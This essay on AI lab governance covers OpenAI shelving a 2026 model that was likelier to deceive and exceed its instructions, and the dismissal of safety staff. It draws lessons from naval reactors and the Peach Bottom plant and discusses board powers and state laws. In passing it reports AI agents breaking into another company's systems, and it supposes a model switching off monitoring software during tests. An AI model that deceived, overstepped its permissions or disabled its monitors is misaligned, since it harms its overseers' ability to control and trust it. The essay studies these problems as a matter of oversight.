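OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the decision to weak results in alignment testing. Compared with its predecessors, the model was likelier to deceive and to go beyond its instructions while pursuing a task.

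Jain gave the reasons for scrapping Astra 6.1, but it is not clear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated would normally have made it, and the Safety and Security Committee could have ordered it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for what appears to have been its own choice, but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

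If Altman agreed with Jain, the episode shows that OpenAI's management will give up a release for safety, whereas if the committee overruled him, it shows that the committee can force management to do so. OpenAI also had business reasons to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions, because its agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

There is better evidence that the committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back. The public learned of these delays through a lawsuit about something else. Other laboratories may have had similar delays that nobody has had to testify about.

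The delays and the shelved model were easy tests of formal authority, because in neither case is a chief executive known to have refused to give way to a formal body. No such refusal at a major laboratory seems to have become public since November 2023. The committee has shown that it can slow a release when management accepts its judgment, but it is unknown how staff would respond if Altman publicly rejected that judgment.

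### Staff who pushed for more caution

In 2023, OpenAI staff demanded the return of both Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. By 2026 Brockman had become a major political donor, and some employees objected. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. On 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft blog post on the company's approach to AI policy and politics, and OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Brockman's political donations.

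OpenAI has hired thousands of people since 2023, so many of those who objected to Brockman's donations had probably never signed the letter for his return. Still, the dispute suggests that employees' personal loyalty to their leaders has limits. It also did the company much less harm than a dismissal would have, because OpenAI could satisfy its staff by clarifying its own position, and Brockman remained president.

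Employees have also organized around safety directly. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition on the pace of development of the most advanced AI. About twice as many had signed the 2023 letter, when the workforce was much smaller. Signing the petition may not have been very risky, because OpenAI was itself calling for the industry to pace development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, linked the speed of the company's work to better monitoring and security after the Hugging Face break-in.

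A petition like this could strengthen a board that wanted to delay a model. Each signatory would know that hundreds of colleagues were also worried, and managers could not easily claim that the whole staff opposed the delay. But people who support slowing the whole industry may not support a unilateral stop that lets competitors get ahead, so some of the 394 might well side with Altman if the committee stopped only OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown for the same reason.

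### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, within days of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Press reports said OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organization.

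The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press and give separate explanations of what they had done:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says he tried to follow the rules, which the company was still working out during the investigation.
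- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

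Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers write in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI later repeated its accusation on the social network X without offering further evidence. They add that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations. Only weeks earlier, Altman had said that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a great idea.

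Neither side's account is easy to check. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its technical secrets, and the three obviously want to defend their conduct. If the rules were still developing, as the three say, both sides could have believed they were right. An independent reviewer could check what each person shared against the written rules in force at the time.

The law probably offers them little help. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, explained that California protects employees who report to the government, the police or their own company, but not those who give information to private organizations. The memorandum with California does not mention a power for the committee to reinstate safety staff. The committee can demand changes to OpenAI's safety practices, so it could ask for clearer rules on working with outsiders, one of the things the three requested.

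They ended their letter with the staff's 2023 slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", but used it to ask an oversight body to protect staff from management. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If so, the committee may hear less about dangerous models from the people who notice problems first, and it has no known staff of its own to investigate.

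## Designing a lab whose safety decisions hold

The official who oversees the US Navy's nuclear reactors works full-time, has a large technical staff and has a say in who may operate the reactors. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has none of these. The naval office began as the personal domain of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for three decades, so it is also a rare example of a government trying to transfer one man's personal authority to a formal position.

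### From Rickover to a written charter

Rickover formally answered to superiors in the Navy and the Department of Energy. But John Lehman, the navy secretary when Rickover retired in 1982, wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obama Torpedoes the Nuclear Navy* (2015) that Rickover had "virtually absolute authority" over the Navy's nuclear ships. Little of this authority was written down. Rickover's successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, recalled in the Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History Part 2 June 2000* (2014) that the only organization chart he knew of was in Chinese and that the rules "had just evolved."

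Before he took over, McKee wanted a law setting out the office's existing powers. The office's supporters quietly attached one to an unrelated bill on captured German art, but lobbyists for defence companies noticed and defeated it. According to McKee, the two nuclear shipbuilders had seen Rickover's departure as a chance to make the office more like the rest of the Navy. On 1 February 1982, President Ronald Reagan instead signed Executive Order 12344, and Congress later gave it the force of law. Congress re-enacted it in December 2025, and under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) it stays in force until another law changes it.

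The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one person in charge of naval reactor work in both departments. The director needs a relevant technical background and serves for eight years unless both secretaries agree to end the term early. The director is responsible for reactors from design to disposal, enforces safety standards, and can go directly to either secretary.

The director also supervises reactor training and approves who is selected and assigned to operate the reactors. In a dispute over whether a ship is safe to sail, many of the officers who had to take sides would have trained in the director's schools and hold posts the director had approved. Few boards do anything comparable to secure the support of senior staff before a confrontation.

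Because the director works for two departments, a navy secretary who wants a ship back at sea cannot act alone to dismiss the director. This protection is limited, since the heads of both departments serve the same president. The director can also leave early for a promotion. In 2015 Lehman objected when President Barack Obama nominated the director, Admiral John Richardson, to be the Navy's top officer before Richardson's term as director was over.

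### Why Rickover's staff stayed

McKee worried that Rickover's senior staff would leave in protest at how the government had treated Rickover. They earned much less than industry would pay, and a British firm offered one of them more than $300,000 a year, but he stayed. The organization held together, McKee thought, because the staff soon came to believe that the programme's principles would not change. McKee had once served on Rickover's staff, and before starting he secured support for new work, including a reactor for a new submarine.

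The staff had good outside options and a leader who seemed irreplaceable, which should have made a revolt more likely. A successor they knew and a promise about the work seem to have mattered more, although this account comes from the successor.

*Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality* (Schratz, 1983) describes how Rickover made himself seem irreplaceable by playing his two bosses off against each other, driving out officers who might have succeeded him, and blocking rival reactor designs. If Schratz is right, the programme depended heavily on one man, and the same arrangement protected him from both pressure to cut corners and criticism.

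Later history answers part of this objection. Rickover left more than 40 years ago, and the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* still credits the culture of personal accountability he created. McKee recalled that the law was an obstacle when officials in the Clinton administration tried to alter the programme. But the charter put into writing an authority that Rickover had spent decades building. Weber thought that a charismatic leader's authority could outlast him only if his followers turned it into rules or custom. A young AI lab that copied the eight-year term would have the rule, but its staff would not yet be in the habit of obeying it.

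### A utility loses its president

Most AI labs are private companies, so a privately owned utility is a closer model for outside enforcement. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had hired six engineers to improve the operators' conduct. The engineers first told the company's managers about the problem, and when that achieved nothing, they reported the operators to the NRC.

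The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities had set up to inspect their own plants, had been warning the company's chief executive about Peach Bottom for more than two years. Even after the shutdown, the executives mainly blamed the plant's operators. They at first refused to show INPO the results of an internal investigation. An INPO manager eventually got to read the material, a stack of interview records about seven inches thick that nobody had summarized. The records included an episode in which everyone in the control room was asleep at once.

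On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the head of a special committee of the company's board. He blamed headquarters for the plant's low standards and pointed out that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and commented that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). Four days later the company announced his early retirement.

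Linville recorded for the NRC that the change was a response to INPO's letter (*Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, 1988). By 7 March the company had elected a new president, and its chief executive was due to retire in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

The NRC let the plant restart two years after closing it. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's costs at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was at most half a percent of the total, so almost all the pressure came from the plant being unable to sell electricity.

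INPO's private warnings to the chief executive had achieved little. Its letter worked within about three weeks because it gave the directors a diagnosis that did not come from management, and because people with money at stake would read it. By then, the shutdown had also been costing the company money for nine months. Neither INPO nor the NRC described staff rallying behind the departing executives, so the case is evidence about outside pressure, not about overcoming loyalty.

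### Winning over the senior layer

Before a dispute arises, a board should know which executives would carry out its decision. This measure has the strongest evidence of any in this section, including the success of coups led by senior officers and the managers who kept Market Basket's shops supplied in 2025.

A board could ask a possible successor what she would tell the staff and have her draft the message. OpenAI's directors do not seem to have asked Mira Murati what she would say. A board could also require its consent before anyone hires or dismisses the head of safety, as the naval director must agree to appointments.

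Naming a successor makes the leader look easier to replace, but it puts the successor at risk. McKee refused to spend six months as Rickover's deputy because, he said, "the landscape is littered with heirs apparent". A board could instead keep two names in a confidential plan, review it every year, and tell the chief executive that the plan exists but not who is in it. The drawback is suspicion among executives who wonder whether a colleague is on the list. A candidate may also leak the plan, encourage the chief executive's dismissal out of ambition, or back out when her own team objects.

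### Giving the board its own staff and data

Directors often work part-time and rely on management for information. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that directors need an independent ally inside the company, such as internal auditors. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such an ally raises E, the board's chance of being informed. The ally also helps the board give reasons that specialists accept.

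Suppose management passes on a serious warning with probability m, and the board's own analysts find the problem independently with probability s. The board then hears about it with probability

1 − (1 − m)(1 − s).

With m = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the figure is 70 percent instead of 50. If the analysts see only what management chooses to send the board, they add nothing, so they need direct access to test results, incident logs and researchers. More than 50 people could go straight to McKee.

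Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect an oversight body to do it. If m fell to 0.2 for this reason, the board's chance of hearing about the problem would be 52 percent, only two percentage points higher than without a paid staff of analysts.

Pate also worried that Philadelphia Electric's plans after the shutdown included so many monitors, committees and outside advisers that employees would conclude top management had no faith in its own line managers. The operators had also resented the six outside engineers, and Pate believed that this probably made their behaviour worse. A few analysts whose tests help engineers find faults are likely to do better than several layers of people who watch the engineers.

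### Blocking a release before dismissing anyone

A narrow power lets the board prevent a particular harm without asking staff to imagine the company under another leader. Whether the leader can be replaced then matters less, and staff have less reason to fear that the company will collapse.

It also requires less certainty. Let q be the probability that the board is right about the danger, H the harm it would prevent, and C the cost of acting when it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if

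q > C / (C + H).

With H = 100 and a loss of 5 from a six-week delay, the board should order the delay if it thinks the danger is more than about 5 percent likely to be real. If dismissing the chief executive would prevent the same harm but cause a loss of 50, the threshold is 33 percent.

A safety body's decisions have to bind management. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. When management ignores an advisory body, its members can do little except complain or leave. OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power, but no chief executive is known to have tested that power by refusing to follow a decision.

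The break-in at Hugging Face showed why the power to block should also cover extensive internal use. A chief executive could comply with each block but move the work where the board cannot see it. Dismissal may then be the only remedy.

### Stating reasons within hours

Staff start explaining a decision to one another as soon as they hear it, so the board should finish writing its own explanation before it votes. The explanation should cover what the tests found, what remains uncertain, what would end the delay, and when the board will look again. If the full evidence would help attackers, a few engineers whom colleagues trust could examine it and report whether it supports the decision.

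The evidence for explaining a decision quickly is mostly indirect. The OpenAI board's vague statement left most employees to rely on what colleagues told them, but hearing the full reasons did not persuade Murati. Experiments have shown that people resent a punishment they consider unjustified, but those experiments did not test whether an explanation within three hours works better than one after three days.

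Explaining a decision quickly also makes mistakes more likely. At Los Alamos, Pete Nanos promptly explained his shutdown, partly by citing two disks that were reported missing but turned out never to have existed. A board that has not checked a claim should leave it out or label it unconfirmed.

### Loosening the tie between shares and one leader

Altman's dismissal put at risk a share sale in which employees hoped to cash out. A lab could hold smaller sales on fixed dates, run by an administrator who cannot cancel a sale over the chief executive's departure. The board could also promise, as Market Basket's did in 2025, that pay and benefits will stay the same.

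These steps would give staff less reason to want the leader back, but nobody has measured how much this would change their behaviour. The captain's bet also suggests that regular share sales have a drawback, because they would make an employee less dependent on the company as well as on the leader. An employee who has sold shares worth several million dollars can afford to resign, so L is lower and her threat to leave is more believable.

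A lab could reduce this second effect by paying part of each bonus over several years to people who stay, whoever is in charge. That costs money and may keep some people who would rather leave. The policy would not protect anyone from a fall in the share price if investors believed only one person could run the company.

### Letting staff answer in private

An outside firm could run a regular, confidential poll to find out how many employees trust the board and how many would comply with a delay they disliked. If the firm published the totals, staff as well as the board would know the results, and nobody would have a list of names to use to pressure the undecided. The high turnout in PeaceHealth's secret ballot is evidence that people will take part.

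Employees who do not trust the pollster can still answer safely if a coin toss hides their answers. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" reveals anyone's opinion. If y is the share who answer "yes", the share whose truthful answer is "yes" is 2y − 1, so a result of 65 percent means a true share of about 30 percent. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the usual margin of error grows from about 4.5 percentage points to more than 9.

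Polls can also mislead because people may not do what they say they would, as Hofling's study of nurses suggested. Answering privately does not remove the fear that colleagues will leave. And a poll that shows overwhelming support for the leader will strengthen him, although a board is better off knowing about that support before it votes.

### What three state laws add

Outside enforcement of AI safety in the United States now depends largely on three state laws. Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

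| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, within limits | No provisions | Protected, with an anonymous internal channel |

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance ensures that this happens (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* also requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's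 *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Stelling and colleagues note that these can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's law similarly requires developers to publish frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a dispute between a board and a chief executive does not count as one.

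Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee, which cannot depend on the findings (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026). A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license such auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

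The reporting channel may matter more to a board than the audit does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes monthly updates to employees who raise concerns and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Directors would therefore learn of some problems that managers had not told them about, although officers would get the same summaries.

The three laws mostly hold developers to rules the developers write. None gives a board a veto or creates a licence that a state could suspend, as the NRC in effect did at Peach Bottom. If a framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, a chief executive who overrules the safety staff has followed it. A board could instead have the framework require its safety committee's approval for each release. Releasing a model without that approval would then probably break the law. A $1 million penalty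 would barely affect a large lab, but the company's lawyers and business partners might refuse to take part in an unlawful release.

Employees who warn outsiders remain exposed to retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for limiting which employees it covers and what they can report. Courts can confirm who holds authority, as Laster did in the Market Basket case, but often too late to affect a confrontation. They also cannot make researchers stay.

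### The first 72 hours of a delay

A hypothetical lab with 2,000 employees plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, its board learns that the model sometimes switches off monitoring software during tests. The directors want six weeks to investigate, but the chief executive thinks the fault is minor and expects a competitor to launch first.

| Time | Without the measures | With the measures |
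|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The directors can stop the release only by dismissing the chief executive, and do so by four votes to three | The safety committee blocks the release for six weeks, and the chief executive stays |
| Monday, noon | They announce a "loss of confidence" and give no details | The board's analysts show all staff the test results and say which ones they have not repeated |
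| Tuesday | The head of research resigns, and a rival offers everyone a job | The chief executive calls the delay a mistake, but the head of research says she will comply while arguing against it |
| Wednesday | More than 1,200 people sign a petition for the chief executive's return | A secret poll finds that 55 percent dislike the delay and 80 percent will comply |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | One director changes sides, the chief executive returns, and the model goes out | The model stays in the lab, and an outside evaluator begins to repeat the tests |

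The captain's bet shows how the measures work together. Suppose an engineer gains 1 if she signs a petition that succeeds (G = 1) and, because of the rival's offer, loses only 0.25 if it fails (L = 0.25). If she feels no duty to the board, she signs when she thinks the petition has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If the test results persuade her that she owes the board some support (a = −0.5), that threshold rises to (0.25 + 0.5) / 1.25, or 60 percent.

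If the senior managers have joined the revolt, she puts its chances of success at 80 percent and signs despite the evidence. If they have stayed but the board has given no reasons, she puts the chances at 30 percent and still signs, because her threshold is 20 percent. She declines only when the managers stay and the reasons convince her. Other numbers would give other results, but these show how a board can lose if it keeps the managers or gives convincing reasons but doesn't do both.

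The second version can also go wrong. The chief executive might resign on Tuesday and invite everyone to follow him to the rival. Even with a successor ready and a checked explanation, the board might lose half its researchers, who could then build a similar model at a company with no such committee. Directors should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept to keep a dangerous model from the public, because they are unlikely to reach agreement during the crisis.

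### Boards that are wrong

These measures would help a board equally whether it was right or wrong. Fukushima's plant manager had good reason to ignore the order to stop pumping seawater. Rickover's office was about as secure as a safety body can be, and Schratz blames that security for the Navy's failure to seriously re-examine other kinds of reactor for two decades. A founder who picks the directors could also use a strong safety committee to delay a rival team's project, and staff would have lost their main way of resisting.

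The rules governing these powers can provide some protection. A block should lapse after a fixed period unless the board renews it with new evidence, and someone outside the dispute should repeat the decisive test. Directors who disagree should be free to publish their reasons. Whoever appoints the board should be able to replace its members, but only after a waiting period, so that nobody can replace them during a confrontation.

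Staff should also keep the right to vote no confidence, petition and resign. PeaceHealth dropped its staffing plan about three months after its doctors first objected. A revolt can usually last that long if it has good evidence behind it, but usually not if it depends on a weekend's panic. Delaying a single model by a few weeks gives both sides time to find out which kind of revolt it is.

### When AI does the work

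Staff have power in these confrontations because the lab cannot run without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has so far required the cooperation of many people, and that AI systems able to do those people's jobs would remove this check.

AI could quickly weaken the ferry crews' threat to walk out. The company had reason to concede 4 million because a walkout would have cost it 10 million. If AI kept 70 percent of the business running, a walkout would cost only 3 million, and the company would let the crews walk out rather than concede.

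In a contest like the one in 2023, this would help the board, since a letter threatening mass resignation would no longer endanger the company's existence. But employees would also be unable to stop a chief executive who ignored a safety warning, and a petition such as "Pacing the Frontier" would lose much of its force. A board that has relied on worried staff to restrain management would have to do it alone.

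Automation would probably concentrate employees' leverage in fewer people before eliminating it. At Market Basket in 2014, a small group of warehouse workers and drivers was enough to leave every store short of goods. In an automated lab, the few people who control the computers, the model's files and the instructions its AI workers follow would have similar leverage, and a chief executive who had their support might not need anyone else's.

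A board's veto should not depend entirely on people choosing to respect it. The release system could require a cryptographic key that only the safety committee holds, and AI agents could lack permission to publish or copy a model without it. The chief executive would then need the committee's cooperation even if every employee and AI worker sided with him. But someone has to build and maintain that system, and the committee needs its own engineers to check that it can't be bypassed.
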